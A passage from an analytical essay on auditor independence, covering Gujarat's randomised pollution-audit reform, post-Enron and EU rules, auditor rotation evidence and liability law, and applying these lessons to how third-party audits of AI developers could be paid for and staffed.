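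Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by visiting unannounced and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of these plants were above the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors seem to have invented readings that made plants look legal but not suspiciously clean.

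Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one, a fall of roughly 80%.

Some firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the new system. The change therefore does not just reflect better auditors being keener to join. These auditors already knew how to measure pollution honestly, and did so much more often when their incentives changed.

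The plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. The size is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group affect it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

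Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest audits made plants cleaner only where the regulator was likely to act on them. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

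### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately, so they tested the reforms as a package. We therefore don't know how much independent payment alone would have achieved.

An auditor profits from going along with a client when F > p × (D + R), and this inequality helps separate the effects of the reforms. Random assignment and the flat fee pushed the client rent, F, close to zero because a plant could no longer drop its auditor or pay it less. Back-checks raised the chance of exposure, p. The accuracy bonus made exposure more expensive for the auditor, and so did the higher fee, because an auditor had more to lose if the regulator excluded it.

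But an auditor with no client rent can still take a bribe or skip the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking and analysing the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant. If nobody had checked the readings, an auditor with a guaranteed fee could have made them up and kept that money. Even the bonus might not have prevented this, because an auditor that fell from the top half to the bottom quarter lost 17,500 rupees, less than it could save by skipping the work. Auditors probably also feared losing their certificates or future assignments.

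The economists did not randomise the parts of the new system separately, but they have some evidence about them. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, which suggests the bonus made auditors more honest. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised somebody might check those reports too.

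Both findings suggest that checking the auditors accounted for much of the effect. But if plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, and back-checks would have had to overcome that incentive. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other, and the evidence doesn't contradict this.

They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant, including equipment to reduce pollution, and the benefits at $7,300. The regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the study. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and each plant pays a fixed price. The approved version included back-checks, but 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among its features.

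India's national rules, issued in August 2025, also provide for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

An 80% fall in false reports is probably too much to expect elsewhere. Gujarat's old system was so bad that plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to do one. Most financial audits are much better, so there is less to improve. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because someone else with the same equipment can repeat a measurement ten days later, which isn't possible with a judgement about whether a loan will be repaid. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's books.

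### Limiting what else an auditor can sell

After Enron, Congress still let companies choose and pay their own auditors, but it limited what else those auditors could sell them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned many services, such as bookkeeping and designing financial systems. The board's audit committee, which hires the auditor, must approve any other work in advance, and companies must tell investors what they pay the auditor for each kind of service.

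Auditors can still sell some services to the public companies they audit, including most tax advice. *Auditor Independence*, an article in the Southern California Law Review, reports that non-audit services made up 18% of the fees these companies paid their auditors in 2021. At Enron in 2000, they made up 52%.

The European Union also bans many services, and since 2016 it has capped fees for the rest. For permitted non-audit services, a listed company, bank or insurer may pay its auditor at most 70% of its average audit fee over the previous three years. If Enron's audit fee had averaged $25 million, the cap would have allowed $17.5 million of other work, and Andersen's total income from Enron would have fallen by only 18%, from $52 million to $42.5 million. The ban on particular services would have mattered more, because it would have stopped Andersen from advising on the Raptors and then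 auditing them.

These rules reduce F, but not to zero. In the earlier example, F was $57.9 million and the expected loss from going along was $25 million. If half of the auditor's profit from the client came from services that the law then banned, F would fall to $28.9 million, which is still slightly more than the expected loss, so the auditor would still gain by going along.

An audit committee can make an auditor less likely to lose the client for saying no to the managers, if the committee is willing to keep that auditor. Before the ban on other services, the auditor in the example would have refused to go along with the managers only if the chance of losing the client was below 43%. The ban raises that threshold to 86%. The ban and the committee are therefore more effective together than either is alone, provided that the committee really is independent of the managers.

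The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argues that these reforms left the basic conflict of interest intact. Its *Accounting's Big Lie* quotes feedback that partners at the accounting firm PwC gave one of their auditors in 2014, which told the auditor to "Build the relationships where the client would never want to leave PwC". That advice conflicts with an auditor's job, which sometimes requires a willingness to lose the client.

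### Do non-audit fees make auditors lenient?

Two well-known papers from 2002 seem to disagree. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson used fee figures that American companies had only just begun to publish. They found that companies that spent relatively more on non-audit services from their auditor were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' estimates rather than on cash. Both can be signs that managers are manipulating reported profits.

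In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied companies in financial trouble and found no significant link between how much a company paid its auditor for other work and the auditor's willingness to give a going-concern warning.

Both results could be right. A missing going-concern warning is much easier to expose than a flattering estimate, so we would expect auditors to be more lenient with lucrative clients on estimates than on warnings.

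But the evidence that auditors were lenient about estimates is disputed. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, found that the link between nonaudit services and accruals depended on how researchers measured accruals, and that it largely disappeared after they adjusted for companies' performance. A company that is growing fast or buying competitors may both need more advice and have accounts that are harder to estimate, even if its auditor is strict.

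Some non-audit work may improve an audit by teaching the auditor about the business. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, found that companies that bought more tax services from their auditors were less likely to have to correct their accounts later. These researchers could not assign fees at random, so all the results could partly reflect differences between the companies.

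The evidence that non-audit fees generally corrupt auditors is therefore weaker than one might expect from the popularity of the bans. The case for stopping auditors from checking their own work is stronger, because that conflict of interest exists even when the fee is small.

### The push to relax the rules in 2026

The SEC eased its auditor independence rules in 2020 and is considering easing them again. In December 2025 its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, a former EY partner, said the SEC was not working on loosening them. In May 2026 he said the SEC would consider revising them over the next year and that the PCAOB should drop its own independence rules, which he called "not really necessary". Both statements appear in The Dig's *Auditor independence*, an article by the former audit-firm consultant Francine McKenna, who strongly opposes the changes.

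Hohl pointed out that some of the PCAOB's rules date from the 1980s and 1990s and conflict with newer SEC rules. He also worried that companies would have fewer auditors to choose from, because private equity investors have been buying smaller accounting firms and deciding that auditing public companies is too expensive. If the rules drive out too many audit firms, the remaining ones face less competition and may be harder to replace.

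McKenna sees the push as another attempt by the largest firms to sell more to their audit clients. She is especially concerned about tax services, because PCAOB rules ban auditors from charging public audit clients tax fees that depend on the result. She also notes that Hohl is a former EY partner, as are the PCAOB's chairman and the head of the body that sets American accounting standards. Their background doesn't prove them wrong, but it is awkward for people deciding how independent auditors should be.

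There is a reasonable case for fewer rulebooks. The SEC, the PCAOB and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, all publish independence rules, and a change by one often forces the others to follow. *Auditor Independence* examined federal court decisions since 2002 and found that judges relied almost entirely on AICPA standards and earlier cases. But Cohn (2026) reports in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* that the AICPA is also reviewing its rules. Simplifying the rules need not weaken them, so the details of any proposal will matter more than the number of rulebooks.

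### When a regulator chooses the auditor

South Korea has tried a stronger reform. Its regulators have long been able to appoint auditors for certain risky companies, such as those caught breaking accounting rules. After a huge accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, the country extended this power to most listed companies. Under a law that took effect in 2018, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must use one chosen by the regulator for the next three.

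During the three-year term, the company cannot dismiss the auditor for being strict, so the audit gives the auditor much less financial incentive to please the company. The auditor may still hope to sell the company something later.

Kim and Yi (2009) studied the older, narrower scheme in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* When the regulator chose a company's auditor, discretionary accruals were lower than at companies that chose their own, which suggests that the designated auditors gave managers less freedom to make the results look better. But the regulator had mostly intervened at companies already under suspicion. Their managers may have become more careful whoever chose the auditor, and the auditors knew that the regulator was watching.

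South Korean companies still pay the auditor and negotiate the fee, and many have complained that assigned auditors charge more. A company that can't choose another auditor has little bargaining power. The flat fee in Gujarat prevented this problem, but a flat fee is easier to set for a few days of pollution measurements than for the audit of a multinational company.

In the United States, Senator Al Franken proposed something similar for credit ratings. His amendment to the 2010 financial reform bill would have created a board to choose which agency gave each new mortgage security or similar product its first rating. Investors would have held a majority on the board, the SEC would have overseen it, and issuers would still have paid for the ratings. The Senate passed the amendment by 64 votes to 35, but the final law instead told the SEC to study the matter and then set up an assignment system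 unless it found a better alternative. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never put a system into effect.

Franken's plan would have stopped shopping from biasing the first rating upward, but issuers could still have bought further ratings and published them alongside it.

A serious objection was that agencies guaranteed a share of the work would have little reason to improve their analysis. The board could have given more work to agencies whose ratings had proved accurate, but accuracy can take years to establish. Some critics also feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-endorsed. Nobody has tried the plan, so its supposed benefits and these objections are all untested.

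### Three ways to pay for an AI audit

Most current rules let AI developers choose and pay their auditors. A government could instead choose an auditor from an approved list and make the developer pay a fixed fee. Or a fund financed by all developers could choose and pay the auditors.

| | Developer chooses, at market rates | Regulator chooses from a list, developer pays a fixed fee | Fund chooses and pays from a levy |
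|---|---|---|---|
| Client rent (F) | Stays in full | Near zero for the audit, but other business with the developer still counts | Near zero for the audit if developers can't influence the fund |
| Independence | Weakest | Strong against the developer, weaker against the government | Depends on who runs the fund |
| Competence | The developer can hire the best expert, or the gentlest | The regulator must know who is qualified | The fund can match auditors to tasks and help train new ones |
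| Cost | Little administration | Staff to keep the list, assign auditors and set fees | The same, plus collecting the levy |

A rule requiring market-rate fees, such as the one in California's SB 813, does little to change what an auditor stands to lose if a client leaves, because that loss is the ordinary profit on future work. Suppose a client pays $1 million a year for its audit, the auditor keeps $200,000 of that as profit, and it expects to have the client for seven more years. At a discount rate of 5%, that future profit is worth about $1.2 million today.

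That may not tempt a large accounting firm, but the audit fee may be only a small part of what the firm would lose. McKenna writes that the biggest accounting firms have alliances with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to market AI software to their clients. If a firm made another $5 million a year from such an alliance and would lose it after a harsh report, F would rise to about $30 million. An independence rule that only regulates audit fees would not cover most of that loss. The same problem arises if a regulator or a fund assigns the auditor, so any of the three systems would also need to restrict other business between the auditor and the company it audits.

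If the regulator chooses the auditor, the developer can no longer reward leniency by rehiring the auditor. The auditor will want to please the regulator instead, which is fine if the regulator wants the truth. But a government that sees its AI companies as national champions may prefer auditors who don't slow them down, much as BaFin was quicker to investigate Wirecard's critics than Wirecard itself.

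Assigning auditors at random would limit this kind of favouritism, but it may produce bad matches. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same measurements. AI has only a few credible evaluators, and one that is excellent at testing whether models can deceive people may know little about protecting models from theft. A regulator could choose at random among the specialists in each subject, but some subjects may have only one or two.

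Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose the third option in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each developer would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie calculate that the top companies, with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion each, would each contribute between $10 million and $50 million. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even $10 million would pay for an audit at the third of their four assurance levels, which already requires someone other than the developer to pay.

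Capital spending may be the wrong thing to tax. A developer that owns its data centres would pay far more than one that rents the same computing power, even if their models were equally dangerous. A levy on the computing power used for training, or on revenue from AI, would be fairer, although companies would have to report these figures honestly.

Who controls the fund matters more. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the initial funding. If the payments are voluntary, developers can threaten to stop them, and the auditor might then have more to lose than if a single developer had hired it.

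Suppose an auditor earns the same profit, F, from each of six developers, and a developer that dislikes its report would drop the auditor 60% of the time. If developers hire the auditor directly, a harsh report puts one client at risk, so the expected loss is 0.6F. If a fund assigns all six audits and drops the auditor, the auditor loses 6F. The fund therefore reduces the expected loss from a harsh report only if the chance that the fund gives in to a developer's complaint is below 10%.

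Financing the fund through a compulsory levy on AI developers would help, because they could not withhold the money. Listed American companies already pay such a levy to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors. The fund could also give auditors fixed-term contracts and be required to publish its reasons if it ended one early.

Governments could do some of the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audits in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were serious, the information was sensitive and the safety claims were expensive to verify. The paper recommends that governments take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave checks of security and company procedures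 to private auditors under public supervision. A large country might need hundreds of public staff for this.

Stein and colleagues describe how these industries divide the work, but not which division gives the most accurate results, so their recommendation rests partly on judgement. They say public bodies are usually more independent but slower to hire and less flexible, which is a problem when models change every few months.

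If there are only a few developers, having a regulator choose their auditors from a list, at fixed fees, would probably achieve most of what a fund could. Who pays the fee matters little if the developer can't choose the auditor, dismiss it or bargain over its pay. A fund becomes more attractive if there are too few good auditors, because it could also pay to train new ones.

An auditor chosen by a regulator and paid from a fund would still depend on the developer for access. If the developer could respond to a harsh report by giving the next auditor fewer documents or less time, auditors would still have a reason to be gentle. Changing who pays will work much better if auditors also have a legal right to see what they need.

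## Does it help to make clients change auditors?

A milder reform lets the client keep choosing and paying its auditor but limits the ties between them. Governments have tried three kinds of rule. Partner rotation makes the audit firm replace the lead partner on the audit after a set number of years. Firm rotation makes the client hire a different audit firm after a set number of years. A cooling-off period makes people wait a set time before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

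### How a time limit changes the auditor's choice

A limit on the auditor's term reduces the client rent, F, because the auditor has fewer years of profit to lose. In the earlier example, the client was worth $10 million a year for seven more years, which made F $57.9 million. If the auditor must leave after two more years, F falls to

$10 million × (1 − 1.05⁻²) / 0.05 ≈ $18.6 million

The expected loss from going along with false accounts was $25 million, so the auditor now does better by refusing to sign. With three years left, F is $27.2 million and the auditor still does better by going along. A ten-year limit therefore changes the decision only in the last three years. An auditor in its third year still has seven more years to protect, as in the original example.

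The other effect starts earlier, because an auditor who must hand over to another firm knows that the successor will read the old files and recheck the client's books. Suppose the successor arrives in seven years, and exposure would still cost the first auditor $500 million. If the successor has even a 10% chance of exposing the false accounts, the first auditor can expect from the start to lose more than it gains by going along with them.

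A new firm has no earlier opinions of its own to defend, whereas EY had years of them at Wirecard. A new partner at the same firm is less free to reveal old mistakes, because the firm would have to pay for them. But a new firm also has client rent to protect, and accusing the client of past fraud could put that rent at risk.

The main drawback of rotation is that the new auditor knows the client less well, so it may find fewer problems, though it may report a larger share of them. If the new auditor has a 60% chance of discovering a problem and the old one had an 80% chance, the new auditor must be a third more likely to report a problem it discovers for the same number to be reported overall.

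### Forty years of firm rotation in Italy

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, so it has the longest record to study. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that new auditors charged 16% less than normal in their first year while working 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour. Their later fees more than recovered the discount. This bidding pattern creates client rent, so rotation seems to restart the rent every few years without getting rid of it.

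The quality of reported profits was also lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. The researchers concluded that the Italian evidence does not support compulsory rotation. Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation* describes further evidence against it from Bocconi University in Milan, where researchers found that the stock market regulator was most likely to caution an audit firm in its first year with a company.

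But the improvement in later years may also come from the auditor no longer being eligible for reappointment. An Italian auditor serves for three years, and the client can renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine years. Auditors want to be reappointed during their first two terms, so Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, expected audits to be strictest in the third, and found that auditors did become more conservative then. They also found signs that investors trusted the accounts more in those years.

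The first paper attributes better late audits to experience, and the second to the auditor having less to lose. Both could be right, since learning should help most in the early years and losing any hope of reappointment should matter only at the end. If the second explanation is even partly correct, some of the improvement would disappear without the limit on how long clients can keep an auditor. Comparing early and late years within Italy can't show whether the stricter last term makes up for the weaker first one.

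### Changing only the partner

Changing only the lead partner costs less than changing firms, because the rest of the team and the firm's files stay. Italy added partner rotation in 2006, which let researchers compare the two rules. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, summarises a study with Jo Horton and Gilad Livne which found that a new partner appeared to improve both the accounts and investors' trust in them. Changing the firm as well brought no measurable further benefit. However, every company in the study also had to change firms from time to time, and the researchers warn that partner rotation might work less well without that rule.

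China provides more direct evidence. Most research on audit quality has to infer an auditor's strictness from the published accounts, but Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, had data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before the accounts are published. They concluded that compulsory partner rotation improved audits in the years immediately around the change, as we would expect if departing partners correct problems before a colleague sees their work and new partners take a fresh look at it.

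The benefit may depend on the market. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 Chinese listed companies and found that audits were better for three years after a change of partner. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weaker legal systems and many competing audit firms, and there was no improvement where a few large firms dominated.

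Partners can also return to a former client, which China allows after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that they were more likely to return when the client had just had large audit adjustments, meaning that its new partner had been strict. The returning partners tended to treat these clients more favourably.

Enron's lead audit partner changed too, but a strict review by the new partner, David Duncan, would have embarrassed his predecessor, who ran the Houston office, and risked losing the office's biggest client. Partner rotation probably helps more if the new partner comes from another office and doesn't report to the previous partner.

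### Why the United States refused firm rotation

After Enron, Congress required audit firms to change the lead partner on a client's audit every five years. It also considered requiring clients to change firms, but first asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), as its investigative agency was then called, to study the idea.

GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) found that America's thousand largest companies had kept their auditors for an average of 22 years, and about a tenth had used the same firm for more than 50. About 79% of the larger audit firms and the companies thought that changing auditors made a failed audit more likely in the new firm's early years. About 59% of the audit firms said they would probably move their most experienced staff to other clients as a required change of auditor approached.

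These answers are weak evidence of what rotation would do, because they came from people who would have to pay for it or lose clients to it. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that outgoing auditors in Italy did not cut their effort, although they charged 7% more than normal in their final year.

GAO also used the survey to estimate that changing auditors might cost a company an extra 43% to 128% of its normal audit fee in the year of the change. But a large company's audit fee was only about 0.04% of its operating expenses. A company with $10 billion in operating expenses would normally pay about $4 million for its audit, and the change would cost it another $1.7 million to $5.1 million. That is worth it only if changing auditors prevents at least an occasional scandal like Enron.

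Andersen's collapse gave GAO a rough test of whether new auditors find old problems. Among large companies that changed auditors in 2001, 10.7% corrected their accounts because of error or fraud, compared with 2.5% of those that did not change. In 2002 the figures were 3.9% and 1.2%.

These gaps are based on few cases. The percentages for companies that changed auditors represent only three companies out of 28 in 2001 and eight out of 204 in 2002. GAO usually couldn't tell who had found the problem (the old auditor, the new auditor, the managers or a regulator) or whether it was found before the company changed auditors. A company in trouble may also be more likely to lose its auditor. GAO concluded that firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to make auditors independent, and advised waiting to see how the other reforms worked.

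The PCAOB raised the idea of mandatory firm rotation again in 2011. Robert Hurt, a Republican congressman, told the House that rotation would have "serious negative consequences" for businesses, investors and consumers, according to the Congressional Record (2013). The House voted 321 to 62 for a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring it, the Journal of Accountancy reported. The Senate had not taken up the bill by then, but the PCAOB never adopted a rotation rule.

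### Europe's ten-year limit

The European Union did the opposite in 2014. Banks, insurers and listed companies must change audit firms after ten years, and the old firm can't audit them again for four years. Lead partners must leave a client's audit after seven years and can't return to it for three.

The limit on an audit firm's tenure has large exceptions. Member states may let a company keep its auditor for 20 years if it invites competing bids after the first ten, or for 24 if it hires a second firm to audit jointly. *Mandatory rotation of auditors* (2022), by the accountants' trade body Accountancy Europe, counted 13 different regimes in 30 countries and found that 18 of the countries allowed extensions after competitive bidding. Inviting bids may get the company a better price, but an auditor that can win again still has a reason to please the managers.

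Germany allowed such extensions for listed companies until the Wirecard scandal. Its 2021 reform abolished them, and companies whose financial year is the calendar year had to comply by their 2024 audits at the latest, according to Gibson Dunn's *Consequences of Wirecard Scandal*. The reform also cut the time a lead partner can stay on a client's audit from seven years to five, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Impact of the FISG for Auditors in Germany* (2021).

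A strict ten-year limit might not have exposed Wirecard much sooner. EY became its auditor in 2009, so a new firm would have started with the accounts for 2019, the same accounts EY refused to approve. The limit could still have helped by making EY more careful in 2017 and 2018, when it would have known that a competitor would soon ask the banks about the money.

### Would AI developers run out of auditors?

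Suppose four firms can competently audit a frontier model, and six developers need an audit. Each firm also advises two of the developers, so independence rules bar it from auditing those two. That leaves 16 of the 24 possible pairs of firm and developer, or about 2.7 eligible firms per developer on average. A developer that has to change auditors then has an average of only about 1.7 firms to choose from.

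If each firm's two advisory clients were picked at random, about one developer in nine would have no other firm to switch to. In 2003, GAO found that large companies faced a milder version of this problem, as many would have had only one or two real choices under firm rotation.

A ban on returning makes the shortage worse if terms are short. A developer needs at least

1 + (years of ban ÷ years of term, rounded up)

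eligible firms. With Europe's ten-year term and four-year ban, two are enough. With a three-year term and the same ban, the developer needs three, which is more than the average developer in this example has.

Yet a ten-year term is too long to do much good in AI. The EU's Digital Services Act limits auditors of online platforms to ten years. If Illinois copied that limit, a firm hired for the state's first compulsory audits in 2028 could stay through 2037. In the earlier example, a three-year limit would keep the client rent below the expected loss from the first audit onward, because at most two more years of profit would be at stake.

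Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from inventing pollution readings, because a reputation for leniency still helped them win work from other plants. AI auditing could have the same problem, since an auditor that must soon leave one developer will be looking for work from the other five, and a harsh report may put them off.

Rotation also has different drawbacks in AI. Developers replace their models so often that an auditor's detailed knowledge of last year's model quickly becomes less useful, but its knowledge of the company's computer systems and of who really makes the decisions stays useful for longer. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at the third of their four assurance levels to take several years, so a three-year limit might remove the auditor just as it reached that level.

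GAO's survey included an option that would need fewer firms. The client would hire an auditor for several years and could not cancel the contract, though the auditor could leave for good cause. Most of the large companies and their audit committee chairs saw no benefit in this, which is unsurprising, since they would lose the power to fire the auditor. But such a contract would protect the auditor from dismissal throughout its term. If an AI developer hired an auditor this way and also couldn't renew the contract, the auditor would have no future audit fees from that developer to protect.

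Compulsory firm rotation for AI developers should probably wait, because so few audit firms are available. Changing the lead auditor every three years or so would be cheaper, and a contract that the developer can't cancel could start with the first audit. But a new lead auditor may not help much. The Chinese evidence showed no improvement where a few large firms dominated, and AI auditing is likely to be that kind of market for years.

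### When almost every expert has worked for a developer

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposed a one-year cooling-off period. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its finance chief or takes a similar post, the audit firm may not audit that company for a year. The rule penalizes the audit firm, which gives the company a reason not to hire its auditor's staff too soon. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez find rotation rules unconvincing but want longer bans on auditors joining their former clients.

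A short wait may do little to reduce the temptation. Suppose a job at a developer would pay an AI auditor $300,000 a year more for five years. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra pay is worth $1.30 million today. If the auditor has to wait a year and the job is still there, it is worth $1.24 million, only 5% less. The wait matters more if the developer might not hold the job open. With a 40% chance that someone else gets it, the value drops to about $740,000. Even a short wait is better than none, and it is more than California will require, since registered auditors there will be able to ask for a job as soon as the audit ends.

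Experts are scarce, so the wording of rules for people moving from developers to auditors makes a large difference. Suppose there are 120 qualified people, 20 from each of six developers, and a fifth of each group left in the past year. A one-year ban on auditing one's former employer would rule out only four people for each developer's audit. A one-year ban on auditing any developer would rule out 24, and a requirement never to have worked for a developer would rule out all 120.

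The narrow ban seems best for most of the work, but it has problems. Former employees of one developer may own its shares and so benefit from a harsh report on a competitor. Some specialities also have far fewer experts. If only six people understand a particular way of stealing models, losing one or two of them to the ban could weaken the audit.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, but would allow exceptions if a long one excluded too many experts. As a compromise, recent employees could still work as technical subcontractors, but the auditor would have to justify this and disclose it prominently. Public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes would help outsiders judge whether the arrangement was reasonable.

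Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this compromise, which is that the lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who did all the real work. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which they say has improved financial audits. Signing gives lead auditors a personal reason to check the subcontractor's work, but they may still lack the expertise to do so. For the most specialised questions, a second expert from a different developer could repeat the former employee's tests.

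## Does it help to make auditors pay for bad audits?

Rotation and independent payment reduce what an auditor gains by going along with a client, while lawsuits and fines increase what it loses if someone finds out. In the earlier example, the client was worth $57.9 million in future profit and the chance of exposure was 5%. With those figures, the auditor is financially better off refusing to sign only if exposure would cost it more than about $1.16 billion in damages, fines and lost business. Few auditors have ever faced losses that large, partly because they are hard to sue.

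### Who can sue an auditor, and for what

The client can sue over a bad audit because it hired the auditor and is entitled to competent work. But the people who lose most from false accounts are usually investors and lenders, who never had a contract with the auditor. Ultramares, a lender, sued the accounting firm Touche, Niven over a balance sheet it had relied on. In 1931 New York's highest court ruled that an auditor who was merely careless did not owe damages to every stranger who read the audit report. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". American states still differ on which outsiders can sue a careless auditor.

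Shareholders of listed companies mostly sue auditors under federal law. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) describes two main routes. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers false statements in the documents a company files when it sells new securities. Investors don't have to prove what the auditor knew, but they can sue only over those documents and have little time to sue. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, covers far more, but investors must show that the auditor meant to deceive them or was reckless, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

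In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* that private investors cannot use Rule 10b-5 to sue someone for aiding and abetting a securities fraud. This made the rule much less useful against auditors, because managers write the accounts and an auditor who goes along with false ones is usually aiding the fraud.

A year later Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which the auditing industry had strongly supported, according to *Auditor Settlements of Securities Class Actions*. When investors sue, they must now give facts that support a "strong inference" of fraudulent intent. The best evidence of what an auditor knew is in its own files, and investors normally can't demand those until a judge has let the case proceed.

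The Act also changed how defendants share the damages. Suppose investors lose $1 billion, the company is bankrupt, and a court finds the auditor 10% responsible. Before 1995 the auditor might have had to pay the whole billion. Now it would normally pay about $100 million, unless it knowingly broke the law.

A 2008 case shows how hard the first hurdle can be. Doral, a financial company, had overstated its pre-tax income by about $920 million, and investors sued its auditor, PwC. The judge dismissed the claim because it seemed more plausible that PwC was, "like the public, duped by Doral". That may well have been true, but the dismissal meant the investors couldn't check PwC's files to find out.

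In 2011 the Supreme Court went further in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders*, ruling that only the person or firm with "ultimate authority" over a statement can be liable for making it. Before then, investors in some parts of the country could sue auditors for taking a substantial part in preparing false accounts. Now they have to base their claims on the audit report itself. If Andersen had helped to design the Raptors after this ruling, investors would have found it much harder to sue over the design work.

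Germany limits how much auditors owe for bad audits. According to Baker McKenzie, the cap for an auditor of a listed company was €4 million per audit before the Wirecard scandal, even for gross negligence. Since July 2021 the cap has been €16 million, with no limit for gross negligence. Even the higher cap is less than 0.1% of the €24 billion that Moechel says Wirecard's collapse cost.

The old cap still applies to EY's Wirecard audits. The insolvency administrator is suing for €1.5 billion, but the cap would limit him to €40 million for ten audits unless he can prove that EY acted intentionally. Glass Lewis' *Wirecard Accounting Scandal Prompts Germany to Act on Financial Market Integrity* notes that the reform still lets only the audited company claim under this rule. Shareholders have to use other parts of German law, which require proof of more than ordinary carelessness.

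### What auditors have actually paid

Honigsberg and colleagues examined American shareholder class actions filed between 1996 and mid-2016. Auditors paid something in 77% of the cases filed from 1996 to 1998, but in only 38% of those filed from 2011 to 2013. Ernst & Young made the largest payment, $335 million, over the travel and franchise company Cendant. Andersen and its international parent body paid $112.5 million of the about $7.2 billion that the defendants, mostly banks, paid over Enron.

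If damages were the only penalty for exposure, a $335 million bill would make the auditor in the example refuse only if the chance of exposure was above 17%. With Andersen's $112.5 million, the chance would have to be above 51%. The average payment, counting the auditors who paid nothing, was $8.4 million, which would not deter this auditor even if exposure was certain. The comparison is a bit unfair, since most of these clients were worth much less than $10 million a year to their auditors. Still, in large cases, most of the deterrence has to come from the fear of regulators or of losing other clients.

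From 2002 to 2015, auditors paid about $1.9 billion to settle these class actions, roughly 1% of the $179 billion or so they earned in audit fees. In 2008 the Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' trade group, estimated that lawsuits cost firms about 15% of their revenue. Its figure covers much more, including legal fees and other kinds of lawsuit. The settlement total also omits 77 payments that Honigsberg and colleagues could not find. It is hard to tell how much of the gap these omissions explain.

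There is good evidence that *Janus* itself reduced lawsuits against auditors, and that the drop wasn't just due to better audits. Shareholders became less likely to sue the auditor even after a company made a severe correction to its accounts, meaning one that cut its profit by 10% or more. The ruling also reduced auditors' legal exposure most in the parts of the country where it had changed the law.

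The courts have recently become a little friendlier to investors. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the accounting firm BDO's audit reports on the insurer AmTrust were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. Under that reasoning, a clean audit opinion would have been almost worthless legally. The SEC and several of its former officials objected, the court reversed itself in 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear BDO's appeal in October 2025.

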